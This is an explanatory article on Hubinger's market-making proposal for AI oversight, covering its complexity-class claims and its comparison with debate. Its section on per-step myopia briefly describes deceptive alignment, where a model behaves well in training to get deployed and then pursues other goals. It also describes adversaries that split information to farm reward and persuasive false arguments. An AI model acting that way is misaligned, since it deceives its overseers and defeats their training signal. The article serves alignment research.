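# How far AI safety via market-making reaches: the complexity claims and the objections to them

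## What does it mean for an oversight scheme to reach a complexity class?

AI safety via market-making is a proposed method for training an AI system to answer questions that people can neither answer nor reliably check on their own. Language models are commonly taught what people want by showing people the models' answers and rewarding the ones they prefer. This works as long as people can tell a good answer from a bad one. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) expect that even experts will struggle to evaluate the outputs of advanced systems directly, and that human feedback will stay scarce relative to the systems it has to steer. Several schemes therefore use the models to help the human judge. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed one of them, debate, in which two models argue for opposing answers and a human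 picks the winner.

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, proposed market-making in his 2020 paper *AI safety via market making*. One model, the predictor, forecasts what a human judge will finally believe about a question, and a second model, the adversary, earns reward for arguments that move the forecast. Hubinger argued that the scheme can in principle answer every question in PSPACE, the class that debate reaches, and in fact every question in the class EXP. If texts may contain pointers (short references to texts that may be too long for the judge to read), he claimed that the scheme can answer every question that some always-halting computer program can settle. The terms in these claims come from computational complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time and memory a computer needs to solve them. Understanding the claims requires knowing what the classes contain and what Hubinger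 counts as reaching one.

### The classes and what separates them

In complexity theory, a problem is an infinite family of yes-or-no questions of the same kind, such as "is this number prime?" asked of every number. Each question has a length n, the number of symbols needed to write it down, and the theory studies how fast the computation needed to answer grows with n. Polynomial growth is growth like n² or n³, while exponential growth is growth like 2ⁿ. For a question of 100 symbols, n² is 10,000 steps and 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰, too many for any computer to run in practice.

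| Class | Problems it contains | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| P | Some algorithm solves them in polynomial time | Given a list of who is willing to work with whom, can the whole group split into willing pairs? |
| NP | Every "yes" has a short certificate that an algorithm can check in polynomial time | Satisfiability: does some choice of true and false for the variables make this logical formula true? |
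| PSPACE | Some algorithm solves them with polynomial memory, however long it takes | Can the first player force a win in Go with a polynomial limit on the number of turns? |
| EXP | Some algorithm solves them in time exponential in a polynomial of n | Does this program halt within t steps, where t is a number in ordinary decimal digits? |
| NEXP | Every "yes" has a certificate, possibly exponentially long, that an algorithm can check in exponential time | Satisfiability for an exponentially long formula that a small circuit describes |
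| R | Some program that always halts solves them | Does this program, n symbols long, halt within 2^(2ⁿ) steps? |

In the satisfiability example, the certificate is an assignment of true and false to the variables that makes the formula true. Anyone who has it can check it quickly by substituting it into the formula. Finding one can be much harder, because a formula with 100 variables has 2¹⁰⁰ possible assignments and no known algorithm always avoids something like a search through them. The EXP example is hard because a fifty-digit step limit takes only fifty symbols to write, but running the program up to that limit can take nearly 10⁵⁰ steps. Without a step limit, the question becomes the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved undecidable, so it lies outside R and every other class discussed here.

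Each class in the table contains the one above it:

P ⊆ NP ⊆ PSPACE ⊆ EXP ⊆ NEXP ⊆ R

NP is contained in PSPACE because an algorithm can check every certificate in turn, erasing each before it writes the next, and so needs only polynomial memory. PSPACE is contained in EXP because a machine with polynomial memory has at most exponentially many distinct states, so if it halts, it halts within exponential time. EXP is contained in NEXP because an exponential-time algorithm can ignore the certificate that NEXP allows. Every problem in NEXP is decidable because a program with no time limit can check every certificate of exponential length.

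It is much harder to prove that each class is larger than the one before. The main tool is the time hierarchy theorem of Hartmanis and Stearns (1965), which shows that a computer with sufficiently more time can solve strictly more problems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* uses it and a similar theorem for certificates to derive that P is strictly smaller than EXP, and NP strictly smaller than NEXP. The time hierarchy theorem also separates EXP from R, because problems that need doubly exponential time, like the last one in the table, are still decidable. Nobody has proved that NP differs from PSPACE, or PSPACE from EXP, although most complexity theorists believe both. Since P and EXP differ, at least one of the three steps from P to EXP must lead to a larger class, but nobody knows which.

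If a scheme lets a polynomial-time judge obtain correct answers to every EXP problem, it provably takes the judge beyond P. A scheme that stops at PSPACE does so only if PSPACE is larger than P, which is almost certainly true but unproven. The claim that market-making reaches further than debate also depends on an unproven assumption, that EXP is larger than PSPACE.

### The judge as an algorithm

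Complexity theory has no theorems about people, so Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm H that reads a text and outputs true or false. This follows the convention, which dates from 1960s papers by Alan Cobham and Jack Edmonds, of treating "solvable in polynomial time" as the formal counterpart of "solvable in practice".

The convention is rough even for computers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it counts an algorithm that takes n¹⁰⁰⁰ steps as feasible and one that takes 2^(0.000001n) steps as infeasible, though the second is far quicker on any input of ordinary size. The convention is even rougher for people, since a person can solve a small satisfiability puzzle with pencil and paper, though satisfiability is probably not in P, but can't multiply a trillion numbers together, though multiplication is in P. Irving and colleagues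 accordingly called their complexity arguments "analogies only". The analogy does preserve the difference in strength between a judge of modest, fixed ability and models with no such limit, and one can ask how much of the models' ability the judge manages to use.

On its own, the judge H can answer exactly the questions in P. Irving and colleagues compared this to supervised learning, where a model learns to reproduce the judge's answers.

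Suppose a single model gives the judge a text x along with the question q, and H checks it. The judge will say yes to q when some x passes the check, so the answer is the truth value of ∃x H(q, x), where ∃ means "there is". This is almost exactly the definition of NP, with x as the certificate. The model can find certificates that the judge could never have found, but however capable it is, it cannot help with a question whose "yes" has no short, checkable certificate. Irving and colleagues compared this case to reinforcement learning from human preferences, where people cannot produce the behaviour but can recognise it (their example is a robot's backflip).

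Many questions, such as whether White can force a win from a given position, have no known certificate of this kind. To prove that White can, a single document would have to give a reply to every move Black might make, then a reply to every move Black might make after that, and so on. The document grows exponentially with the length of the game, so a polynomial-time judge cannot read it.

### Debate as a game played on a formula

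Debate avoids the problem by letting an opponent choose which part of the document the judge, H, sees. Two models, Alice and Bob, see the question and state their answers. They then take turns making short statements in a zero-sum game, and at the end H reads the transcript and names the winner.

The mathematics becomes clear on a quantified Boolean formula, a logical formula in which "there is" (∃) or "for every" (∀) governs each variable. Here is a small one:

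∃x ∀y ∃z: (x or y) and (y or z) and (not y or not z)

The formula means that there is a value of x such that, for every value of y, there is a value of z that makes all three brackets true. Alice claims that the formula is true and Bob claims that it is false. They choose values in the order the variables appear, Alice for the ∃ variables and Bob for the ∀ variable. The judge then substitutes the three values and checks the brackets.

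Alice should open with x = true, which makes the first bracket true whatever happens later. The other two brackets both hold exactly when y and z have opposite values. Alice chooses z after Bob chooses y, so she can pick the opposite value. She therefore wins whichever value Bob picks, so the formula is true. If she had opened with x = false, Bob would have set y = false and made the first bracket false.

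Now move z in front of y:

∃x ∃z ∀y: (x or y) and (y or z) and (not y or not z)

The brackets are the same as before, but Alice must choose z before Bob chooses y. Bob then sets y equal to z. If both are true, the third bracket fails, and if both are false, the second one does. Alice loses however she plays, so this formula is false. In both games, the side with the true claim has a winning strategy. This holds for every quantified formula, because the formula means "Alice has a choice such that, whatever Bob chooses, Alice has a choice …".

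A formula with 100 alternating variables has 2¹⁰⁰ possible plays. Bob makes 50 of the moves, so a written proof that Alice can always win would need a line for each of his 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) possible sequences of moves. The debate transcript contains a single play of 100 values, and the judge checks only that play.

The complexity class that debate reaches depends on the number of turns. If Alice makes one statement and Bob doesn't reply, the class is NP. If Bob may reply once, the judge can settle formulas of the form ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), a class called Σ₂P that complexity theorists believe is larger than NP. Each further turn adds a quantifier and climbs one level of the polynomial hierarchy. If the number of turns may grow polynomially with the length of the question, the class is PSPACE. Irving and colleagues proved that for every problem in PSPACE, one can choose a polynomial-time judge such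 that optimal play in a debate of polynomial length gives the right answer. Their proof takes one line because a textbook result turns every PSPACE problem into a quantified formula of this kind.

The textbook result is easier to follow in a form they also describe. Suppose a computation runs for 2ᵐ steps but uses only polynomial memory. Alice states what the memory contains at the end and at the halfway point. Bob names the half where he thinks she lied. Alice states the contents at the midpoint of that half, Bob chooses again, and after m rounds they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check. The limit on memory matters because Alice has to write out the whole memory at each midpoint. An EXP computation may fill an exponential amount of memory, which would make her statement too long for the judge to read.

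Irving and colleagues also apply the method to counting primes. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes below 16, when there are six. She must say how many are in each half of the range, and she says four in the lower half and three in the upper. The lower count is correct (2, 3, 5, 7), so Bob challenges the upper. Alice divides her three into one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15, and Bob challenges the second group. She then claims one prime in 12 and 13, and one in 14 and 15. Bob challenges the last pair, and Alice, who has to put her extra prime somewhere, says that it is 15. The judge, who has checked a few additions, now tests one number, finds that 15 is 3 times 5, and declares Bob the winner. If Alice had said six at the start, Bob would have had no winning challenge. Counting the primes below 2¹⁰⁰ would take 100 such rounds.

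### Hubinger's definition of access

In July 2020 Hubinger generalised this way of measuring debate to other training schemes. In his terms, a scheme *accesses* a complexity class when the following holds:

An oversight scheme reaches a complexity class if, for every problem in the class, the judge has a polynomial-time strategy under which every optimal model answers every question of the problem correctly. A model is optimal if it does as well as possible on the scheme's training objective when the judge uses that strategy.

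Because the clause about the problem comes before the clause about the strategy, the judge may follow a different procedure for each problem, and no single procedure has to work for the whole class. The judge in the prime-counting debate checks sums and tests one number, while a judge of a Go debate checks the rules and counts the score. Whoever designs the strategy must also know the problem well enough to turn it into a procedure. In Hubinger's proofs, this means having a program that would solve the problem given enough time and memory. Such a program is easy to write for "is this position won for White?", but nobody has one for "would this policy be good for the country?", and membership in a complexity class is not even well defined for a question of that sort.

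The test also requires a correct answer from "every model that is optimal", not just from one of them. If a wrong answer could earn the same score as the right one, a model that gives it would also be optimal, and the scheme would fail the test for that problem.

The models may use any amount of time and memory, and only the judge has to be quick. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that the original debate framework requires the honest side to be able to simulate exponentially many steps of computation. Hubinger likewise assumes that training reaches the optimum. The second formula above shows why optimal play matters. The formula is false, so Bob can always win if he plays correctly. But if Alice sets x and z to true and Bob carelessly sets y to false, all three brackets hold, and the judge declares a false formula true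 without having made a mistake. A transcript is good evidence only if both sides have played well, and the judge cannot tell from the transcript whether they did.

So if a scheme accesses a complexity class, someone who already knew that the model was optimal would be justified in believing its answers to problems in that class, even if the judge could not verify them. Under this definition, we have to trust the training process rather than each individual answer, which is an improvement only if we have good reason to think that training reaches the optimum.

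Hubinger also lets the judge query the model during training. Debate does not need this, because its judge reads a transcript and decides. In Hubinger's proofs for market-making, the judge asks the model further questions and uses the replies. The time limit covers the judge's work in writing each question, reading the reply and doing something simple with it, but not the model's work in producing the reply. For instance, a judge might ask what state a long computation was in one step earlier and derive the next state from that. This takes the judge little time, even if a correct reply depends on an exponentially long history. Without such queries, the judge's strategies in these proofs would not run in polynomial time, so a good part of the scheme's reach comes from allowing queries. They also make the judge rely on the model that is being trained.

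Finally, Hubinger's results are lower bounds. A proof that a scheme accesses EXP shows that it reaches at least that far, but not whether it reaches further. For debate, an upper bound is also known. An algorithm can compute the outcome of optimal play in polynomial memory by exploring the tree of possible debates one branch at a time and storing only the current branch. Debate with a polynomial-time judge and a polynomial number of turns therefore solves exactly the problems in PSPACE. In 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues showed that any problem such a debate can decide can also be decided by a debate in which the judge reads only a number of bits of the transcript proportional to the logarithm of n.

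The results for the other schemes included no comparable upper bound, and the classes assigned to them have changed. Hubinger's first list, of 16 July 2020, put market-making at EXP and the basic form of amplification at PSPACE, a lower class. In this form of amplification, a model learns to imitate a human who may consult that same model. Six days later, in *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, Hubinger applied the market-making argument to amplification and moved amplification up to EXP as well, though neither scheme had changed.

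## How does market-making train its predictor and its adversary?

Market-making trains its two models together and needs the human judge only once per question. For a yes-or-no question, the procedure that Hubinger published in June 2020 runs as follows:

1. The predictor reads the question and forecasts the probability that the judge will finally give to "yes".
2. The adversary writes an argument meant to change that forecast as much as possible, in either direction.
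3. The predictor reads the question again with the argument attached and makes a new forecast.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the forecast stops moving or the rounds reach a limit.
5. The judge reads the question with all the arguments and states a final probability.

Training then adjusts both models and moves on to another question. After training, the developers deploy the predictor and discard the adversary. A user who asks the predictor a question gets its first forecast, with no arguments and no judge. In *AI safety via market making*, Hubinger expected a fully trained adversary to be of little use anyway, because the predictor keeps learning to account for whatever the adversary would say.

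### The two losses

A loss is a number that training tries to make as small as possible. Write pₜ for the forecast in round t and p* for the judge's final probability. The predictor's loss in round t is the cross-entropy between the two:

−p* log pₜ − (1 − p*) log(1 − pₜ)

For a given p*, this is smallest when pₜ equals p*, so the predictor does best by forecasting the judge's final view exactly. The adversary's loss in round t is

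−|pₜ₊₁ − pₜ|

The minus sign makes the loss lower when the change is larger, and the absolute value makes the direction of the change irrelevant. The true answer to the question affects training only through what the judge ends up believing, since neither formula includes it.

No forecast follows the last argument, so Hubinger gives two possible substitutes, the judge's answer p* or the output of one more run of the predictor. The second is for training methods that differentiate the loss through whatever produced the substitute, which is possible for a neural network but not for a person.

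In an example with invented numbers, the question is whether a lower speed limit reduced accidents on a road, and the judge settles on a probability of 0.75 after three rounds.

| Round | Forecast | Argument | Next forecast | Predictor's loss | Adversary's loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.60 | Accidents were already falling before the limit changed | 0.30 | 0.61 | −0.30 |
| 2 | 0.30 | Traffic doubled that year, so accidents per car fell much faster than before | 0.80 | 0.99 | −0.50 |
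| 3 | 0.80 | The records for one month are missing | 0.75 (the judge's answer) | 0.57 | −0.05 |

The predictor's loss in round 1 is −0.75 × log 0.60 − 0.25 × log 0.40, or 0.61 with natural logarithms. A perfect forecast of 0.75 would have given a loss of 0.56. By that standard, the predictor did almost as well as possible in round 3 and badly in round 2.

Training scores all three forecasts against the same final answer, including the first, which the predictor made before seeing any argument. This pushes the first forecast from 0.60 towards 0.75. If the point about traffic reliably follows the point about the earlier fall in accidents, the predictor should also learn not to drop to 0.30 when it has seen only the point about the earlier fall. The adversary would then get almost no reward for its opening argument, because its reward comes from what the predictor has failed to anticipate.

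In Hubinger's informal description, the adversary tries to change what the judge thinks, while the formula measures the change in the predictor's forecast. Using the forecast as a stand-in saves a lot of human time, since the judge doesn't have to report a new opinion after every argument. But early in training, the adversary can be rewarded for arguments that would move a poor predictor but not the judge. The predictor's own loss should correct this, because a forecast that shifts in response to an argument the judge ignores will end up far from p*.

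### When the rounds end

The written procedure allows the rounds to stop at convergence, after a fixed number, or at whichever comes first. If they stop after a fixed number, the judge may still be far from a settled view, and the predictor will learn to forecast whatever the judge thinks at that point. When a commenter on *AI safety via market making* raised this, Hubinger replied that he had convergence in mind.

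That leaves questions that take longer to settle than any in training. The commenter's example was an educated person in 1690 being asked whether liberal democracy is a good idea. People have argued about it for centuries since and have not converged. Hubinger said he couldn't answer whether a predictor trained on quicker questions would forecast the view a judge would reach in the end or the view after some typical number of rounds. He said it depends on facts about how neural networks generalise that nobody knows yet.

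A working system also needs a numerical definition of "stops moving". Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Coordination*, stopped when the last three forecasts were within 0.2 of each other, or after ten rounds. This test is loose, since forecasts of 0.45, 0.55 and 0.65 pass it even though every argument moved the forecast in the same direction and the answer changed from no to yes.

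Gho and colleagues prompted one language model to play both parts, with no training and no human judge, and compared the accuracy of its first and last judgements on five sets of questions with known answers. The average gain was between 6 and 10 percentage points for the Qwen3 family of models, and ranged from a loss of 1 point to a gain of 5 for the GPT and Llama families. So reading the arguments often helps, but a user of the full scheme sees only the first forecast. Training is supposed to bring the benefit of the arguments into that forecast, which this experiment could not test. The toy version that Holmes (2024) built as a notebook in *Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making* could not test it either, because it lacked the reinforcement learning and backpropagation steps that would change the models.

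### Why a stable forecast should mean something

The scheme takes its name from prediction markets, where people trade shares that pay $1 if an event happens. If a "yes" share costs $0.60, the market's implied probability of the event is 0.60, and a "no" share costs $0.40.

A trader with $60, too little to shift the price, might still be able to change the probability of the event itself. If she can raise it to 0.90, she buys 100 "yes" shares at $0.60, which are then worth $90 on average, and makes $30. If she can instead lower it to 0.30, she buys 150 "no" shares at $0.40, which are then worth $0.70 each on average, and makes $45. In both directions, her profit grows in proportion to the distance between the new probability and the price. She makes $1 for each hundredth upwards and $1.50 for each hundredth downwards, but the adversary's loss counts both directions equally.

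Suppose the price stays at $0.60 while such traders are in the market. If one of them could still push the probability down to 0.30, she would buy "no" shares and then push it down, and anyone who expected this would sell "yes" shares until the price fell. A stable price therefore already reflects every such move, including those nobody has made yet.

In market-making, the event being forecast is the judge's final "yes", and arguments can change its probability. The predictor acts as the market maker, the dealer who quotes prices, and the adversary as the trader. Hubinger concluded that a stable forecast estimates what the judge would believe after hearing all possible arguments on either side. He called this "a sort of reflective equilibrium", a philosophers' term for beliefs that further reflection would not change.

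Training runs for a limited number of rounds, whereas a market need not stop. Hubinger responds that once the forecast has converged, no single further argument can move it much, because the adversary would already have used any argument that could. This is reasonable if the adversary always finds the most effective argument. But a weaker adversary may stop because it can't find any more arguments, and the forecast will look just as stable.

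The predictor also forecasts what the judge will believe rather than what is true. One commenter pointed out that a person who no longer changes their mind may still be wrong, and Hubinger accepted that some false arguments might convince a judge more than any true ones, even after the judge has heard every counterargument.

### Paying for changes of mind

While working on market-making, Hubinger found that it closely resembled an older proposal by Katja Grace, *How to buy a truth from a liar*. Grace imagined a buyer who needs the answer to a yes-or-no question and knows an expert with plenty of evidence but no reputation for honesty. The buyer can check whether each piece of evidence is genuine but not whether the expert has shown all of it, so the expert can argue for either answer.

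Her solution is to pay the expert each time the buyer changes their mind within a set period. If the full evidence supports "yes" but the expert leaves the buyer believing "no", the expert has missed a payment, because revealing the rest of the evidence would have changed the buyer's mind once more. The expert's most profitable strategy must therefore end with the buyer believing the right answer. A buyer could cheat by refusing to admit a change of mind, so Grace suggested committing to a bet or an action that depends on the buyer's stated belief when the period ends. Market-making avoids this problem because the payment depends on the predictor's forecasts, which anyone running the training can read.

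*Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) gives an example that shows why Grace's argument needs payment for repeated changes. A reader gives an event a probability of 0.1. A persuasive claim raises this to 0.4, but the claim and its context together raise it only to 0.2. A seller paid for the immediate effect does better by leaving the context out. By Hubinger's measure, the claim alone earns 0.3, while the claim with its context earns 0.1. If there is another round, supplying the context then earns a further 0.2 by lowering the forecast from 0.4 to 0.2, so the correction comes one round late.

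Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of debate, had considered Grace's proposal and decided that it was untenable, because with repeated rewards a patient liar would split the information into ever smaller pieces to collect more of them. Splitting gains nothing if all the pieces move the forecast in the same direction, since six steps from 0.2 to 0.8 earn the same 0.6 as a single jump. But it increases the reward when the evidence is mixed. Suppose the forecast starts at 0.5 and the full evidence would take it to 0 or 1. Releasing everything at once earns 0.5. If the adversary instead releases pieces that each move the forecast by 0.1, up or down with equal chance, the forecast takes 25 steps on average to reach 0 or 1, and the adversary earns 2.5. With pieces that move it by 0.01, the average is 2,500 steps and the reward is 25.

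### Per-step myopia

Hubinger's remedy is to require per-step myopia, meaning that each model should optimise only its reward for the current step. A myopic adversary has no reason to save information for later, so in each round it releases everything that pushes the forecast in its chosen direction.

The predictor needs the same restriction, even though its task is only to predict, because its forecast influences which argument the adversary sends next and therefore what the judge ends up believing. A predictor that planned ahead could make early forecasts that steer the judge towards an opinion that is easy to predict.

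Hubinger saw the requirement of per-step myopia as an advantage because he worried about deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training only so that people will deploy it, and then pursues something else. A model that gives no weight to the future has no use for such a plan. Debate can't use per-step myopia, because a debater has to plan several statements ahead to win. At most, the debater can be required to care only about the current debate. Hubinger thought this would be hard to enforce, since an inspector would have to work out whether the debater's planning stops at the end of the debate. In market-making, an inspector only has to detect whether a model plans across steps at all, which he suspected would be considerably easier. He proposed adding a term to both losses that penalises signs of such planning, with the predictor helping the judge look for them. Whether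 training can produce myopic models in this way is a separate question.

A drawback of per-step myopia is that the adversary can miss arguments that take more than one message. Suppose an argument has two halves, and the first alone doesn't change the forecast. A myopic adversary gets no reward for sending the first half, so the forecast can be stable even though the two halves together would overturn it. The adversary avoids this problem only if both halves fit into one message.

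### Free-text answers

A probability alone gives no reasons, and Hubinger expected the predictor to get at least some answers wrong, so he extended the scheme to questions of any kind. The predictor now assigns a probability to every text the judge might write as a final answer, which language models can already do by predicting a text piece by piece. Its loss becomes the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the text the judge actually wrote. The adversary earns reward when its argument changes these probabilities, and a natural measure of the change is how badly the old probabilities predict the new ones. The rounds run as before. The deployed predictor can then write the sort of answer the judge would give after hearing the arguments, including the judge's reasons.

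Hubinger also expected market-making to give a different result from debate when answers are free text. Suppose engineers ask what caused an outage, and the candidates are a software update, a power failure, a broken cable and an attack. Two debaters each defend one answer, so the judge hears the best case for only two of the four. In market-making, the adversary can argue for the cable in one round and the attack in the next, whenever doing so would move the forecast. The final belief should then reflect every position that could convince the judge. A yes-or-no question has only two positions to defend, and Hubinger expected the two schemes to give much the same result there. He thought market-making's result was probably better in general but didn't believe this very strongly.

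Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh extend the idea from forecasts to decisions of any kind. Their mechanism records which action the judge would choose after each message. At the end, the judge uses all the messages to estimate how much each one improved the choice, and the reward is that estimate minus the message's cost. A misleading claim therefore loses its reward once a later message supplies the missing context. In Hubinger's version, the reward for a round depends only on the next forecast, so a later correction doesn't change it. A misleading claim keeps earning reward until the predictor has learned to expect the correction.

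### Letting the adversary query the predictor

Hubinger changed one step after publication. At first the adversary received the question, the earlier arguments and the predictor's current forecast. In the corrected version, the adversary can also ask the predictor any question, including ones that nobody has asked the judge, and cite the replies in its arguments. The proofs that market-making reaches PSPACE and EXP depend on this change. A further addition, cross-examination, lets the adversary question stored copies of itself to expose earlier lies.

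## Does market-making reach only NP?

In *AI safety via market making*, Hubinger argued that market-making should be at least as useful as debate. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who wrote the Alignment Newsletter, disagreed in the comments. He liked the simplicity of looking for the point where the judge stops changing their mind, but he thought market-making would answer far fewer questions than debate for the same amount of reading by the judge. In complexity terms, he put debate at PSPACE and market-making at NP. In response, Hubinger let the adversary query the predictor.

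### What the judge has to work out

A market-making judge has to work out the right answer from the arguments, whereas a debate judge only has to decide which of two arguments is better. The market-making judge also has no reason to trust the source of the arguments, because the adversary is rewarded as much for a false statement that moves the forecast as for a true one. The judge can therefore safely rely only on what they can check.

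For a judge like this, the arguments must add up to a complete proof short enough to read, like the certificates that define NP. Shah thought even this was optimistic, because the adversary looks for the arguments that are most persuasive in one direction, which may not be the most relevant.

He offered the comparison with NP as an analogy and did not prove that the scheme can go no further. By the same reasoning, the judge could ask for a certificate of "no" instead of "yes", which would add the problems whose "no" answers are easy to check. Problems where neither answer has a short proof stay out of reach. These probably include the long quantified formulas that debate can settle.

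### Adding a list when the judge can add only two numbers

Shah's example was a list of N numbers and a judge who can add only two numbers at a time. Each argument may mention two numbers and claim what they add up to. Addition is easy for any real judge, so the long list stands for a computation too large for the judge to follow.

In a debate over the sum of the list 3, 5, 2, 7, Alice claims 20 and Bob claims 17, which is correct. Alice has to give a subtotal for each half, and she gives 8 for the first and 12 for the second. The judge checks that 8 + 12 = 20. Bob challenges the second subtotal, so the judge adds 2 and 7, gets 9, and declares Bob the winner. The judge could skip adding 3 and 5 because Bob would have gained by exposing an error in that subtotal, but chose to challenge the other one.

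Each challenge halves the part of the list in dispute, so the transcript grows with the logarithm of N. A list of 1,024 numbers takes about ten additions to the transcript, and a list of a million takes about twenty.

The adversary in market-making can't use this shortcut. If it claims that the second half adds up to 12, no opponent has a stake in the opposite answer, so the lack of objections isn't evidence for the claim. The adversary might correct itself in a later round if the correction moves the forecast. But showing that 12 is wrong only removes one argument for 20 and doesn't give the judge the total. In the debate, exposing a single error was enough because the judge only had to choose between Alice and Bob.

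The market-making judge needs to see every addition to be sure of the total. For the list 3, 5, 2, 7, the additions are 3 + 5 = 8, 2 + 7 = 9 and 8 + 9 = 17. A list of N numbers takes N − 1 additions, so the transcript grows in proportion to N.

Shah concluded that market-making would be worse than debate in one of two ways. If both schemes use transcripts of the same length, market-making produces a less useful model. A judge who will read 100 additions can settle a debate about the sum of 2¹⁰⁰ numbers, but can add up only 101 numbers in market-making. If market-making uses much longer transcripts to make up the difference, training takes more work, because the judge has to read the whole transcript for each training question.

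### Hubinger's reply: quote the predictor

Hubinger called this a very good point and answered it by changing what the adversary may say. The adversary still can't ask the judge to trust its own claim about a subtotal, but it can quote the answer to which the predictor gives the highest probability when asked "what is the sum of this half?"

In his solution, the judge listens to only two forms of argument:

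1. For a list with one number, a₁: "The sum is a₁, because the sum of a one-number list is that number."
2. For a list with n numbers, where n is greater than 1: "The sum is z, because the predictor's most probable answer for the first half of the list is x, its most probable answer for the second half is y, and x + y = z."

If n is odd, the first half is shorter. The judge can verify the quotations by asking the predictor the same two questions, and can check the single addition. No other argument persuades the judge.

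Hubinger then claimed that an unexploitable predictor, one whose forecast no available argument can move, gives the correct sum of any list as its first forecast. The proof uses strong induction, showing that the claim holds for lists of one number and that it holds for a longer list if it holds for all shorter lists.

When the list has one number, only form 1 is available, and the judge will accept it only if it gives that number. If the predictor forecast anything else, the adversary could use this argument to change the forecast. An unexploitable predictor therefore gives the right answer.

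Now take a list of n numbers, where n is greater than one, and suppose the predictor is right about every shorter list. Only form 2 is available. Both halves are shorter than n, so both quoted subtotals are right, and the judge checks their sum. The adversary can therefore argue only for the correct total. If the predictor forecast any other total, this argument would move the forecast, so an unexploitable predictor gives the correct total here too.

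### A predictor that says 20

Suppose the predictor gives 20 as the sum of 3, 5, 2 and 7. Whether the adversary can correct this answer on the original question depends on the predictor's answers about the parts.

| What the predictor says | Question on which the adversary can move it | The argument |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3, 5 gives 8; 2, 7 gives 9; the whole list gives 20 | The whole list | The quoted subtotals are 8 and 9, and 8 + 9 = 17 |
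| 3, 5 gives 8; 2, 7 gives 12; the whole list gives 20 | The list 2, 7 | The quoted answers for 2 and 7 are 2 and 7, and 2 + 7 = 9 |
| As in the row above, and 7 alone gives 10 | The list 7 | The sum of a one-number list is that number |

In the second row, the predictor's error is consistent. When the question is about the whole list, the adversary can only quote 8 and 12, which support the wrong total of 20, so it can't change the predictor's answer. Asking about 2 and 7 exposes the error. In the third row, the predictor also gives a wrong answer for 7 that supports the 12, but the judge can see the 7. No matter how the predictor spreads its error across questions, the adversary can change its answer to at least one of them.

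Debate also traces a false total back to something the judge can check, but it does so within a single transcript. Market-making spreads the search over separate questions, each with its own arguments and its own judgement. This makes the transcript for any one question very short:

| Numbers in the list | Additions the judge checks in a debate | In market-making without quotation | In market-making with quotation |
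| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 1,023 | 1 |
| 1,048,576 | 20 | 1,048,575 | 1 |

Hubinger described this as convincing the judge in constant time. "Constant" refers to the number of arguments rather than the number of words, because the quoted question still has to identify half of the list, for example as "numbers 1 to 512".

The short transcripts also depend on training the predictor on the sub-questions they quote. Without training on the list 2, 7, the predictor could keep answering 12 and 20 without losing anything. Hubinger suggested sometimes running the training procedure on the quoted sub-questions, perhaps choosing those where it would help most. A list of 1,024 numbers has 2,047 sub-lists of this kind, including itself and the single numbers, so training could cover them all. Training could not cover all the sub-lists of a list of 2¹⁰⁰ numbers, so the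 predictor would have to generalise from those it had seen. The proof assumes a predictor that is unexploitable on every question, so this difficulty does not arise there.

### Why the adversary's own word is not enough

Quotation matters because the adversary can't choose the numbers it quotes. If form 2 let the adversary state the subtotals itself, it could respond to a forecast of 17 by stating 8 and 12 and arguing for 20, or to a forecast of 20 by stating 8 and 9 and arguing for 17. Both arguments would pass the judge's check that the two subtotals add up to the total. The adversary would then have an argument against every forecast, including the correct one, so no predictor could be unexploitable.

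If the judge ignored unsupported subtotals, arguments could only add numbers on the list or subtotals the judge had already checked, and the transcript would again need N − 1 additions. Shah's objection therefore holds for market-making as Hubinger first described it, where the adversary can't quote the predictor's other answers.

Gho and colleagues tested a version like this, in which the adversary didn't quote the predictor's answers to other questions. They reported accuracy up to 8% higher than debate's, though debate showed larger relative gains in some configurations. These results are weak evidence against Shah's objection, which concerns questions that need more steps than the judge can read. The benchmark questions, such as whether a common belief is true or an excuse is reasonable, may need only a few arguments.

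Quotation can also shorten arguments outside arithmetic. Shah worried that a misleading argument might need a rebuttal too long for the transcript. Hubinger replied that the adversary could instead quote the predictor's answer to "Should the judge be convinced by this argument?" If the answer is no, the judge can disregard the argument without reading the full rebuttal.

### Relying on answers the judge cannot check

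With quotation, the judge accepts subtotals they cannot verify. On a list of 1,024 numbers, the judge checks one addition and relies on the predictor for two sums of 512 numbers each. The judge can trust those sums because a wrong one would itself be exploitable, either directly or through an error in one of the smaller sums it depends on.

Debate also needs some trust of this kind. Hubinger's *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, the July 2020 post containing his general proofs, notes that without the assumption of optimal play, debate reaches only NP if one counts just the problems whose answers the judge can verify. A debate judge relies on the opponent to challenge any false subtotal, while a market-making judge relies on training having removed it.

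This is a reasonable basis for trust once training has finished, but during training the quoted answers may be wrong. Suppose the predictor correctly gives 17 for the whole list but still gives 12 for 2, 7. The adversary can quote 8 and 12, the judge's check passes, and the judge concludes that the total is 20. Training then penalises the predictor for its correct answer. Shah expected quotation to make such bad training signals much more common. He accepted that the predictor would eventually learn the correct answers in the summing example, because each claim depends on claims about shorter lists, down to ones the judge can check. Once the predictor has learned the short lists, it can learn the longer ones from them. Where questions have no such order, two wrong answers might support each other.

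Another commenter objected that the proof assumed too much. They wrote that if we can suppose the predictor is right about all smaller questions, we could suppose the same about debaters, and debate would reach just as far. Hubinger replied that the proof establishes this by induction, starting from one-number lists, rather than assuming it. He had also tried a similar induction for debate and found that it failed, because debate gives guarantees only for trees of arguments that the judge can evaluate, which limits them to polynomial length.

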